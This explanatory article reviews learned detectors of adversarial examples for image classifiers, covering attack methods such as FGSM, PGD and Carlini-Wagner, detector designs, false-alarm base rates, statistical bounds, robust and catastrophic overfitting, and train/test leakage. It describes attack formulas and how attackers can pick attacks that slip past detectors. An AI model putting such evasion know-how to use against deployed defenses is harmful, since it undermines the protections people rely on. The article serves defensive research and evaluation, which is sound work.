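# Over-fitting in learned detectors of adversarial examples, and what disjoint training and test sets can rule out

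## How a learned detector is built and tested

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. For example, an image classifier can label a photograph correctly and then confidently mislabel an altered copy that no person could tell from the original. Some researchers try to build classifiers that withstand these inputs. Others leave the classifier unchanged and add a second model that labels each input as clean or adversarial, so that the system can reject adversarial inputs or send them to a person. A second model that learns its rule from training data is a learned detector. The classifier it protects is the base classifier, and that classifier's network architecture is the backbone.

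Learned detectors tend to score very well in the papers that introduce them, and readers tend to suspect over-fitting, which roughly means doing well on familiar data and badly on new data. Authors often reply that their training and test data were completely disjoint, meaning that no item appears in both. How much this rules out depends on what counts as an item. Building a detector requires images, an attack, a base classifier and many settings, and a test can change any one of these while keeping the rest.

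### Adversarial examples and the common attacks

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a review by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), defines a perturbation as the difference between an original input and its adversarial counterpart, and an attack as a method for producing that counterpart. An attacker with white-box access has the classifier's architecture and parameters, while one with black-box access can only observe its outputs.

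The best-known adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image network from Google, classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. After the researchers shifted the photograph's pixel values by 0.007, the network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reprints the picture.

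The 0.007 is the perturbation budget, ε, which caps how far the attacker may move from the original. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, formalise the cap as a set of allowed perturbations around each input. Researchers usually limit the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm), but also commonly limit the Euclidean length of the whole change (ℓ2). Units vary between papers. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, a quarter of the full range, while the detector work below mostly uses ε between 1 and 4 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is under 2% of the range.

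Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes can matter by considering a unit that multiplies n input values by weights of average size m and adds up the products. If the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total increases by εmn. This increase grows with n even when ε is fixed, and a 32-by-32 colour image already has 3,072 values. Other researchers have disputed that this is a full explanation, but it leads directly to an attack.

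The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes how the classifier's loss changes with each pixel value and moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss: x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), where J is the loss, θ the classifier's parameters and y the true label. It takes a single step, so it needs little compute, but it often misses adversarial examples that a search with more steps would find.

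Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats a smaller version of that step many times, pulling the image back inside the budget after each one. Mądry and colleagues start it from random points within the budget. The basic iterative method, which is similar but starts from the original image, appears in much of the early detector literature.

The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W), which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), looks for the smallest perturbation that produces the wrong label. It minimises the size of the perturbation plus a constant times a penalty for failing to fool the classifier. In the paper's average case on small colour images, where each attack had to force a chosen wrong label, C&W succeeded every time and FGSM 51% of the time.

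### From base classifier to detector

*On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) describes one of the first learned detectors, and its procedure is still a good template.

They first trained a base classifier, a 32-layer ResNet, which is a convolutional network whose shortcut connections add the input of each block of layers to its output. The data came from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They trained on 45,000 of the training images, used the other 5,000 to pick the best version of the network, and reached 91.3% accuracy on the clean test images. They then froze the classifier's weights.

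Next they attacked it by generating an adversarial counterpart of each training image, using one attack at one setting. This gave a balanced set of 45,000 clean images labelled 0 and 45,000 perturbed images labelled 1. They did this separately for FGSM, for the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 versions of the basic iterative method, and for two versions of DeepFool, which estimates where the nearest class boundary lies and steps towards it until the label flips. Each detector therefore trained on adversarial examples from a single attack.

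The next choice is the detector's input. It could take raw pixels, but Metzen and colleagues used activations, the numbers that one layer of the base classifier passes to the next, and attached the detector as a small branch partway along the ResNet. A middle position worked best for FGSM and the iterative attacks. The features there are already fairly abstract, but the network still keeps the full spatial resolution. A later position worked better for DeepFool. The drawback of using activations is that the detector depends on the network that produces them.

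The branch is a small convolutional network. Its output, p_adv, lies between 0 and 1 and is interpreted as the probability that the input is adversarial. Training ran for 20 passes over the data, and only the detector's weights changed during this stage. The loss was the standard cross-entropy, which equals −log(p_adv) for a perturbed image and −log(1 − p_adv) for a clean one, so a confident mistake produces a large loss.

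The detector outputs a probability, so someone has to pick a threshold above which an input is flagged as adversarial. A lower threshold catches more adversarial inputs but raises more false alarms. The threshold is best chosen on validation data that is separate from the training and test sets.

To test the detector, Metzen and colleagues generated an adversarial counterpart for every CIFAR-10 test image, shuffled them with the originals, and had the detector classify each image separately as clean or adversarial. They call its accuracy "detectability". Since half of the images are clean, random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

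When the detector was trained and tested on the same attack, detectability exceeded 80% for every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and 90% for those that pushed it below 10%. Attacks with larger budgets reduced the classifier's accuracy more and were easier to detect. The result is impressive, and was surprising in 2017, because a person could see no difference between the original and adversarial images at any of these settings.

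This test counts every perturbed image as adversarial, whether or not it fooled the classifier. If an attack leaves the classifier at 30% accuracy, the classifier still gets 30% of the images labelled "adversarial" right. The detector is therefore tested on recognising that an image was attacked, which is close to, but not the same as, recognising an adversarial example.

The second experiment used larger images from ten randomly chosen classes of ImageNet, a much bigger photograph collection. The base classifier was VGG16, an older convolutional network without shortcut connections, so the experiment also tested a backbone other than ResNet. Detectability was 85% or more at every setting except the ℓ2 iterative attack at its smallest budget, where the detector did no better than guessing. A detector trained on a larger budget of the same attack classified 78% of these cases correctly, so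 the perturbations were detectable and the first detector's training had simply got stuck. The test set held only 500 images before perturbation, so one image and its perturbed counterpart together account for 0.2 percentage points.

In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) used a simpler method. They gave the classifier one extra output class and trained it to put adversarial inputs there, which worked for over 80% of them on two of three datasets. They also proposed a statistical test that compares a batch of inputs with the training data. The test requires no training on attacks, but it needs around 50 adversarial inputs at once and cannot identify individual ones.

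### Detectors that fit statistics of the activations

A different family of detectors describes what clean activations normally look like and measures how far a new input departs from that. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, compute two numbers per input. For the first they take the activations φ(x) in the last hidden layer and ask how many training images of the predicted class lie nearby:

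K(x) = Σᵢ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

The sum runs over the training images xᵢ of that class, and σ sets how close an input must be to a training image to count as near. The second number comes from running the classifier 50 times with random units switched off (dropout) and measuring how much the outputs vary. An adversarial input should have a low density, a high variance, or both. A logistic regression, one of the simplest models to fit, combines the two numbers into one score.

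Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, summarise the clean activations more compactly. For each class c they compute the mean activation μ_c, and for all classes together one covariance matrix Σ, which records how activations vary around their class means. The score of an input is its negative Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

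M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The inverse matrix gives more weight to departures in directions where clean activations hardly vary. They compute this score at several depths of the network, and a logistic regression again learns how to weight each depth.

These detectors have far fewer adjustable parameters than Metzen's branch network, which leaves less room to memorise training images. It is less clear whether they avoid depending on the attack used in training. Feinman and colleagues criticised Metzen's design because it is trained on only a subset of all possible attacks, and nobody knows how comprehensive that subset is. The criticism is fair, but their own detector also learned from adversarial examples. It computes its statistics from clean data alone, but the logistic regression that combines them was trained on examples made with the same attacks used in the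 test.

### Scores, thresholds and the base rate

At a given threshold, a detector's detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags. As the threshold falls from the top of the scale to the bottom, both rates rise from 0 to 1. Plotting the detection rate against the false-positive rate gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve, ROC-AUC, equals the probability that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random clean one. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect ranking.

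By this measure, Feinman and colleagues report 0.926 on handwritten digits and 0.855 on CIFAR-10. They pooled several attacks and added randomly noisy images to the clean class. Within CIFAR-10, the score ranges from 0.722 for FGSM to 0.954 for an iterative attack that continues well after the predicted label has changed. Lee and colleagues report 0.999 for FGSM and 0.958 for C&W, using a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and the same attack in training and test.

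Comparing such figures directly is mostly a mistake. When Lee and colleagues ran a detector in Feinman's style, it scored 0.559 against C&W on that ResNet, whereas Feinman's group had reported 0.922 on CIFAR-10. The two set-ups used different networks and different uncertainty measures (Lee's group used the classifier's top probability instead of dropout), so the two scores do not contradict each other.

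ROC-AUC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Lee and colleagues have a striking case in a neighbouring task, where the detector must notice photographs of house numbers that reach a CIFAR-10 classifier by mistake. The classifier's own top probability, used as a detector, had an ROC-AUC of 0.899, which sounds respectable. At a false-positive rate of 5% it caught 32% of the foreign images. Their full method had an ROC-AUC of 0.991 and caught 96%. (Their tables call clean inputs "positive", so the detection rate at 5% false positives appears there as the true negative rate at a 95% true positive rate.)

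How many of a detector's alarms are correct also depends on the base rate, the share of incoming inputs that are adversarial. Laboratory test sets are often half adversarial. Suppose that in use the share is 1 in 10,000, and that the detector has a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate. Out of a million inputs, 100 are adversarial, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 999,900 clean inputs, or 49,995. Of the 50,090 alarms, 95 are correct, or about 0.2%.

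The detection rate has little to do with this. Raising it to 100% would add five correct alarms. What counts is the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | False alarms per million inputs | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 49% |

Even in the last row, an alarm is about as likely to be false as real, and a false-positive rate that low is hard to verify on the usual data. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 clean images, so a detector with a 0.01% false-positive rate would raise one false alarm on it on average. A detector that raised none could still have a true false-positive rate of about 0.03%.

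The rate of 1 adversarial input in 10,000 is an assumption. A system under sustained attack would receive a larger share, and some systems can tolerate many false alarms if each is easy to check. Accuracy on balanced data accounts for neither factor. A detectability of 90%, with errors split evenly between the two classes, means a false-positive rate of 10%. At the assumed rate, fewer than one alarm in a thousand would then be correct.

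### Two faults under one name

People use "over-fitting" for two different faults of a detector. The clearest distinction between them comes from a neighbouring field, the detection of trojans, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in an AI model and can set off with a trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the final report of TrojAI, a trojan-detection programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. TrojAI's detectors examine whole models, while the detectors above examine single inputs, but both learn from examples. The report reserves "over-fitting" for detectors that memorise the data they have seen instead of learning general features of trojans, and uses "over-specialization" for tuning a detector to one round of the programme's competition at the expense of other kinds of data.

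Carried over to adversarial examples, over-fitting in the narrow sense means doing better on the training items than on new items from the same distribution: new photographs, but the same attack, budget and base classifier. Over-specialisation means doing well on new items of the kind used in training and badly on other kinds. (There is a third use, which concerns the base classifier. Some researchers have suggested that adversarial examples exist because classifiers over-fit. That is a separate question from whether the detector does.)

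A detector can over-fit to its training images or to the attack that produced them. Suppose one detector stores all of its FGSM training images and flags an input only if it matches one of them. It is perfect on the training set but misses attacks on new photographs, so a few hundred fresh FGSM images would expose the failure. Suppose another has learned that FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by the same amount, up or down. This pattern also holds for new photographs, so even a million fresh FGSM images would not reveal a problem. A batch of C&W images would, because their perturbations are not uniform in size.

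The test for memorisation compares a detector's scores on training items with its scores on new items of the same kind. The test for over-specialisation compares its scores on new items of the same kind as the training items with those on new items of another kind. Reese and colleagues ran detectors on the training, test and holdout data of one round to test for memorisation, and on models from other rounds to test for over-specialisation. Neither comparison can replace the other. A low score on an unfamiliar attack is not enough to identify the fault, because a detector that had only stored its training images would also fail there.

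Metzen and colleagues measured their same-attack scores on test photographs that the detector had not trained on, with the attack and the base classifier unchanged. These scores are good evidence that the detector did not simply memorise its training images. Metzen and colleagues also tried each detector on the attacks it had not trained on, with uneven results, and evidence about over-specialisation has to come from those runs.

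## What disjoint training and test sets can show

High accuracy on a test set disjoint from the training set is very good evidence that a detector has not only memorised its training items. A detector that only stores its FGSM training images flags nothing on new photographs, so it is right about half the time on a test set that is half adversarial. The chance that it scores 90% or more on even 50 independent test items is below 1 in 8 million. We can draw this conclusion without knowing how the detector works.

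A disjoint test set also reveals partial memorisation. If a detector has learned something general and memorised the rest, its score on new items falls to the level it can reach using only the general part.

### How precisely a test set fixes the error

The relevant mathematics is an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. Let p be the detector's true error rate, meaning its share of mistakes over the whole distribution that the test items come from. Let p̂ be its share of mistakes on n independent test items. Then for any margin t,

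P(|p̂ − p| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

The left side is the probability that the measured error rate differs from the true error rate by more than t. Setting the right side to 0.05 for 95% confidence and solving for t gives t = √(ln 40 / (2n)). With 1,000 test items the margin is about 4.3 percentage points, and with 10,000 it is about 1.4. If a detector errs on 5% of 10,000 test items, its true error rate is between 3.6% and 6.4%, with at least 95% confidence.

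The formula does not depend on the number of parameters or the size of the training set, so a detector with a hundred million weights gets the same margin as a logistic regression with two. The guarantee does not hold for the score on the training items, because training picks whichever detector happens to do well on those items.

In the CIFAR-10 test by Metzen and colleagues, half of the 20,000 inputs were perturbed copies of the other half, so the inputs were not all independent. Treating each photograph and its copy as one item with a score of 0, ½ or 1 avoids this problem, and Hoeffding's inequality still applies because it covers any score between 0 and 1. The margin is then 1.4 points. For their ImageNet experiment, with 500 photographs, it is 6.1 points, so a measured detectability of 85% could really be 79%, which is still well above the 50% expected from guessing.

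### What the inequality assumes

The test items have to be independent of one another. Ten crops of one photograph carry little more information than one crop, so counting them as ten items makes the margin of error too small. The test items also have to be independent of the training items, which is a stronger condition than having no file in common.

The designers must choose the detector before they see its test results. If they compare m versions on the test set and report the best, the probability that at least one score is badly off can be m times as large, and the margin grows to √(ln(40m) / 2n). For 100 versions and 1,000 test items, the margin is 6.4 points instead of 4.3. This increase is small, but it is valid only if the designers fixed all 100 versions in advance. If they use the scores to change the detector and then test again, the number of versions they could have produced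 is much larger than the number they tried, and this correction no longer applies.

Finally, the test items have to come from the distribution that the claim is about. This requirement can fail even without an attacker. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a written version of a keynote lecture, Goodfellow (2018) describes a photo he took with his phone of an apple in a mesh bag. A state-of-the-art vision model tagged it only as "material". Benchmark photos are mostly clean, typical views of their subjects, so a score that is accurate for them can still be a poor guide to performance on the photos people upload.

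### A perfect detector that works at one strength

Hoeffding's inequality applies to p, which is defined for the distribution that the testers sampled. A hypothetical detector that relies on FGSM's uniform step size shows how little the inequality may imply about any other distribution.

In a smooth part of a photograph, such as a clear sky, many neighbouring pixels have the same value. After an FGSM attack with ε = 4, on the scale from 0 to 255, two of these neighbours are nearly always either still equal or 8 apart, because the attack moves each pixel up or down by 4. The exceptions involve pixels where the gradient is zero or the value is already at the end of the scale. Suppose a detector counts the differences between neighbouring pixels and flags an image if differences of 8 are much more common than differences of 7 or 9. Ordinary photographs have no such excess. If every photograph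 in the collection has some smooth area, the detector makes no mistakes on the training images or on any number of new ones.

If the attack instead uses ε = 2, the telltale difference becomes 4, the detector flags nothing, and its accuracy on balanced data falls to 50%. Hoeffding's inequality still holds, but classifying all 10,000 new photographs correctly puts the error rate below 1.4% only for photographs that FGSM has attacked at ε = 4. An attacker could cause this failure without knowing that a detector existed, by using attack software with a different default setting.

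A real detector would learn something messier than this, and how much real detectors depend on attack strength has to be measured. But a disjoint test set cannot distinguish the made-up detector from one that has learned what adversarial examples have in common, because both get a perfect score.

### Four attacks are a sample of four

A detector test samples photographs, attacks, attack strengths and base classifiers. If the testers attack 10,000 photographs with FGSM at one ε on one ResNet, they have sampled 10,000 photographs but only one attack, one attack strength and one base classifier. The result is precise for that combination but is weak evidence about how the detector would perform with others.

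The weakness can be put in numbers. Suppose that the attacks that matter form a population, and that the testers draw k of them at random, leaving out any that the detector trained on. The detector catches all k, where "catches" means something fixed beforehand, such as a detection rate above 90%. Let q be the share of attacks in the population that would escape it. The probability of k successes in a row is (1 − q)ᵏ. The largest q that keeps this probability at 5% or more is the 95% upper bound:

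q = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

For k = 4 this is 53%. So a detector can pass on four unseen attacks out of four and, as far as the statistics go, still miss half of all attacks. For k = 2 the bound is 78%, for a single attack it is 95%, and for ten it is 26%. Getting it down to 5% takes 59 attacks. (The same formula gives the 0.03% mentioned earlier, with 10,000 clean images in place of k attacks.)

The same reasoning applies to architectures, but the sample size depends on the claim. Metzen and colleagues obtained good results on a ResNet and on VGG16, but they trained new detectors for each. This gives a sample of two for the claim that their method works on a new architecture, so the bound is 78%. They did not test whether one trained detector carries over from one architecture to another.

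All of this is optimistic because it assumes that attacks are drawn at random, and real attacks are not. Researchers mostly test the attacks that public software offers, and many of these are similar. For example, the basic iterative method and PGD both repeat the FGSM step. Testing four similar attacks may give little more evidence than testing one, so four attacks could show 53% at best. Real attackers also deliberately choose attacks that evade the detector.

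### When somebody chooses the inputs

Goodfellow makes this last point more generally. Most machine learning assumes that examples are "independent and identically distributed" (i.i.d.), meaning that they all come from the same distribution and none affects the others. He argues that both parts of this assumption fail in security settings. The inputs are not identically distributed, because an attacker deliberately seeks out unusual ones. They are also not independent, because an attacker who has found one input that causes a mistake can send it repeatedly, which Goodfellow calls a "test set attack".

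A detector's measured miss rate can be accurate and still not predict its miss rate under attack. If a detector misses 1% of adversarial inputs drawn at random, an attacker who can see which inputs get through will need about 100 tries to find one that does, and can then send it a million times. The miss rate in use is then close to 100%. For this reason, Goodfellow does not regard two models with the same error rate as equally secure. He prefers the one whose mistakes are harder to find, and the error rate doesn't measure that difficulty.

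He also argues that the difficulty depends on who moves first. If the attacker does, the defender can train on the attacks and usually wins, which he considers not much more interesting than ordinary data augmentation. If the defender moves first and the attacker can react, the problem becomes "extremely difficult". When researchers pick an attack, train a detector on it and then test on new photographs with the same attack, they are testing the easier case.

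The i.i.d. test is still useful. A detector that fails on new photographs altered by a familiar attack is unlikely to do better against an inventive attacker, and some attackers only run standard software with standard settings.

### A guarantee for a changed distribution

Sometimes the new distribution is at least partly known, for instance because somebody has published a new attack. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, proved a bound for this situation. Let S be the distribution that the detector was tested on, T the new one, and h any detector from some family, such as all possible weight settings of one network. Then

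err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The first term, err_S(h), is the error rate on the old distribution. A disjoint test set measures this term, to within Hoeffding's margin.

The term ½ d(S, T) measures how much the distributions S and T differ for this family of detectors. Two detectors in the family may disagree with each other more often on inputs from one distribution than on inputs from the other. The term is the largest such difference in disagreement rate over all pairs of detectors, and it doesn't depend on the correct labels.

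The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of err_S and err_T that any single detector in the family achieves. If λ is large, no detector in the family does well on both distributions, so a good score on S is no reason to expect a good score on T.

The made-up detector above illustrates the bound. Suppose the family has four members, which flag an excess of 8s, an excess of 4s, either excess, or nothing. S and T are each half clean and half FGSM, with ε = 4 in S and ε = 2 in T. The detector for 8s has err_S = 0. The detector for either excess makes no mistakes on S or T, so λ = 0. The detector for 8s and the one that flags nothing disagree on half of S and none of T. No pair has a larger gap between its disagreement rates on S and T, so ½ d(S, T) = 0.5. The bound therefore allows an error rate of up to 50% on T, which is the error rate of the detector for 8s.

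In that example λ was zero, so the family contained a detector that handled both strengths. Training on S alone gave no reason to prefer it.

Estimating d(S, T) requires inputs from T, though not their labels, so nobody can do it for an attack that does not exist yet. Estimating λ requires labels as well. The bound is also rarely low for neural networks. If the clean halves of S and T are alike, and the network is flexible enough to tell the two attacks apart, ½ d(S, T) is about 0.5, and the bound does not rule out a detector that does no better than guessing on T. Because the bound is only an upper limit on error, a detector may do far better on T than it guarantees, and the way to find out is to test the detector on T.

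### Robust overfitting

Over-fitting to the training images and over-fitting to the training attack have occurred separately, and in extreme form, in adversarial training, which trains the base classifier itself on adversarial examples so that it labels them correctly. No detector is involved, but the procedure is similar. Researchers attack the training images, fit a network to the results and test it on new images. They also record the scores after every pass through the data (an epoch), which shows when each kind of over-fitting begins.

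Adversarial training looks for the classifier parameters θ that solve

min over θ of Σᵢ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the perturbation δ within the budget Δ that raises the loss ℓ the most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. PGD and FGSM both approximate the inner maximum.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained classifiers against PGD and attacked the test images with PGD throughout. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the share of attacked test images that the classifier got wrong reached a minimum of 43.2% soon after epoch 100, when the learning rate drops for the first time. Then it rose, and by the end of training it was 51.4%. On the training images, the loss under the same attack kept falling. They call this robust overfitting and found it on four datasets:

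| Dataset | ε | Lowest test error under PGD | Test error under PGD at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The ImageNet figure varied by about 9 points over the last epochs. The others were steady, and the 8.2-point rise on CIFAR-10 is far larger than the margin of error for 10,000 test images.

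This is over-fitting in the narrow sense, and a disjoint test set exposes it. The attack was the same in training and testing, so the damage showed only on new images. Detecting it also required attacking those images, because on clean test images the CIFAR-10 classifier's error fell slightly over the same period, from 13.9% to 13.4%.

Early stopping worked better than the other remedies, which were penalties on large weights and two forms of data augmentation, cutout and mixup. All of these left a higher error at the end of training. TRADES, a newer training method, had a reported error of 43.4%, which was widely taken as a real advance over PGD training. Rice and colleagues found that this figure came from stopping early at a checkpoint chosen by its score on the test set, and that the error was 50.6% when TRADES ran to the end of training. Plain PGD training reached 42.3% when they chose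 its checkpoint in the same way, with the same network and attack.

Choosing a checkpoint by its test score breaks the rule that designers must choose the model before testing it, though in this case at least it did little harm. With a smaller ResNet, Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images to decide when to stop training. The checkpoint they chose this way had a test error of 46.9%, against 46.7% for the checkpoint with the lowest test error.

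Researchers only partly understand why this happens in adversarial training, when ordinary deep networks can train for a very long time without getting worse. *Understanding Overfitting in Adversarial Training via Kernel Regression* (Zhang and Li, 2023) studies a simpler model that approximates very wide networks. In the cases it analyses, adversarial training without regularisation can generalise worse than standard training, but with a suitable amount of regularisation it generalises better. The results are for perturbations that shrink towards zero, so they suggest an explanation for real networks but do not prove one.

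Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared over twenty adversarial training methods under identical conditions. They scored each method partly by its accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of several strong attacks with no settings to tune. Averaging a network's weights over the course of PGD training raised this accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 44.33% to 50.49%. They did not measure how much of the gain came from reducing robust overfitting.

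### Catastrophic overfitting

Training against FGSM is much faster than training against PGD, but it can fail in a way that testing on new images does not reveal. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 against plain FGSM with ε = 8/255. The network classified 85.18% of clean test images correctly, but 0.00% of images attacked by PGD with the same ε. They named this collapse catastrophic overfitting and found that it happens within a couple of epochs.

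Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, plotted accuracy during training for the same kind of network and the same ε. Around epoch 13, accuracy under FGSM jumps on both the training and test images, while accuracy on the test images under 10-step PGD plunges. Someone who tested the network only with FGSM would see a sudden improvement, even on images disjoint from the training set. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli therefore describe the fault as overfitting to the weaker attack and explicitly distinguish it from overfitting to the training data.

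The mechanism resembles that of the made-up detector. Wong and colleagues suggest that the network becomes robust only to the changes that plain FGSM produces, which are −ε, 0 and ε. To check, they ran PGD on a collapsed network and found that the perturbations lay between zero and the limit more often than for a healthy network. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that, after the collapse, a small step in the FGSM direction fools the network more often than the full step.

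Two changes to the attack support this account. When Wong and colleagues started FGSM from a random point within the budget, which produces in-between values, accuracy under PGD rose from 0.00% to 44.01%. When they kept the random start but doubled the step to 16/255, which pushes every value back to the limit, accuracy fell back to 0.00%.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, showed that the random start is less effective than it first seemed, because it does not prevent the collapse. They argued that it helps mainly by making the average perturbation smaller. According to Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's account of their results, plain FGSM training fails above ε = 6/255 and the version with a random start fails above 9/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also produced the collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer and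 a few filters, so it does not require excess capacity, the usual explanation for over-fitting.

Detecting this fault does not require disjoint data. Wong and colleagues ran a 5-step PGD attack on one small batch of training images after each epoch and stopped training when accuracy suddenly dropped. With plain FGSM training, stopping early in this way produced a network with 38.86% accuracy under PGD. Detecting robust overfitting does require new images, but the attack used in training is enough.

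The analogy with detectors is limited. Adversarial training recomputes the attack on the network as it changes, so training can shape the network in a way that weakens the attack. In the basic procedure of Metzen and colleagues, the base classifier is frozen, so nothing the detector learns can weaken the attack. A detector trained this way need not collapse as suddenly, but it can still depend on patterns specific to one attack, and a test with that attack would miss the problem because the test examples contain the same patterns.

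### What researchers have found since 2025

Catastrophic overfitting has not gone away. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 against FGSM with a random start at ε = 16/255. They compared the checkpoint that did best against 10-step PGD with the network at the end of training:

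| Accuracy on | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 54.69% | 80.80% |
| FGSM | 34.31% | 76.62% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 26.01% | 0.00% |
| C&W | 18.41% | 0.00% |

Accuracy under the training attack more than doubled while accuracy under the other two attacks vanished. Zhao and colleagues explain this by comparison with trojans, also called backdoors. They propose that the FGSM perturbation develops a faint pattern typical of the image's true class, and the network learns to predict the label from the perturbation. To test this, they penalized perturbation patterns shared by images of the same class. With the penalty, accuracy under 10-step PGD was 33.99% at the end of training. This fits their explanation, but a penalty can also stabilize training for other reasons.

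They also tried GradAlign, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's proposed remedy, which keeps the loss gradients at nearby points aligned. It collapsed in all three runs at ε = 16/255.

There may be a warning sign before the collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes "abnormal" adversarial examples, for which the attack lowers the loss it is supposed to raise. A few of them appear before the collapse, and a training penalty that suppresses them prevents it. The initial weights also matter. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025), a ResNet-50 trained from scratch with FGSM at ε = 8 ended with almost no accuracy on test images under PGD, while fine-tuning pretrained models at the same ε was stable. *SORA* (2026) surveys many remedies, including random starts, extra penalties and step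 sizes that adapt during training.

Results can also vary with the random seed. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) includes a control experiment that ran FGSM training with an up-to-date recipe three times, changing only the seed. One run collapsed, and the other two reached 49.34% under AutoAttack, close to the best fast methods. A paper that reported a single run would have had a good chance of missing the failure, so the number of training runs is another sample size that matters when judging a test.

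PGD, which exposed all these failures, can also be too weak a test. Pan and Yao ran a fast method called ELLE three times on CIFAR-10 and each time kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under 10-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images. In the final evaluation, the three networks had similar accuracy under that attack, averaging 50.74% with a standard deviation of 3.46 points. Under AutoAttack, the average was 32.46% and the standard deviation 25.27 points. With three runs, a spread that wide means at least one network was below 20%.

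## How sets that look disjoint can still share information

Two sets can have no file in common and still not be independent, and Hoeffding's margin of error requires independence. This fault is usually called leakage, meaning that information about the test items reaches the detector, or the people designing it, before the test. It is common in other fields too. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan collected reports of leakage from 17 fields, affecting roughly 300 papers. They also reanalysed work on predicting civil wars, and the apparent advantage of complex models over logistic regression disappeared once they fixed the leaks.

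Detectors of adversarial examples are especially exposed, because researchers make the adversarial half of the data out of the clean half.

### An image and its adversarial copy

Suppose someone attacks 1,000 clean images, pools the results with the originals, and splits the 2,000 rows 80/20 at random. No row is in both sets, but every row has a partner, which is the clean or attacked version of the same image. A test row's partner is equally likely to be any of the other 1,999 rows, and 1,600 of those are in the training set. So about 320 of the 400 test rows, or 80%, have their partner in the training set.

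This can raise or lower the score, because partners have opposite labels. A detector that finds the most similar training image and repeats its label gets those 320 rows wrong, guesses on the other 80, and scores about 10%. A detector that gives the opposite label scores about 90%. Neither has learned anything about perturbations, and both would score 50% on new photographs. Real networks are not this crude, but their scores on such a split could still be too high or too low.

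The detection rate is more likely to be too high when the pool contains several adversarial versions of each photograph. PGD and the basic iterative method change a photograph in similar ways, so a PGD image in the test set may have a nearly identical image in the training set with the same label. If a random 20% of the images go into the test set and each photograph has one clean and four adversarial versions, the chance that a test image has at least one other version of the same photograph in training is about 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%.

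A grouped split prevents this by dividing the photographs first and then attacking each part separately, so that all versions of a photograph stay on one side. In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) divided the photographs 80/20 and then made an adversarial copy and a randomly noisy copy of each one within its own part. They counted the noisy copies as clean so that the detector would not simply learn to flag any disturbance.

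Even with a grouped split, partners can meet again when the detector computes its features. The detector that Ma and colleagues built uses local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which they estimate as

LID(x) = −( (1/k) Σᵢ log(rᵢ / r_k) )⁻¹

Here rᵢ is the distance from x to its i-th nearest neighbour in a batch of 100 clean images, and the sum runs over the k nearest. The estimate is high when the neighbours all lie at nearly the same distance from x, which is typical of high-dimensional regions. Adversarial images should have higher values than clean ones. The detector computes the estimate from the activations at every layer and combines the results with a logistic regression.

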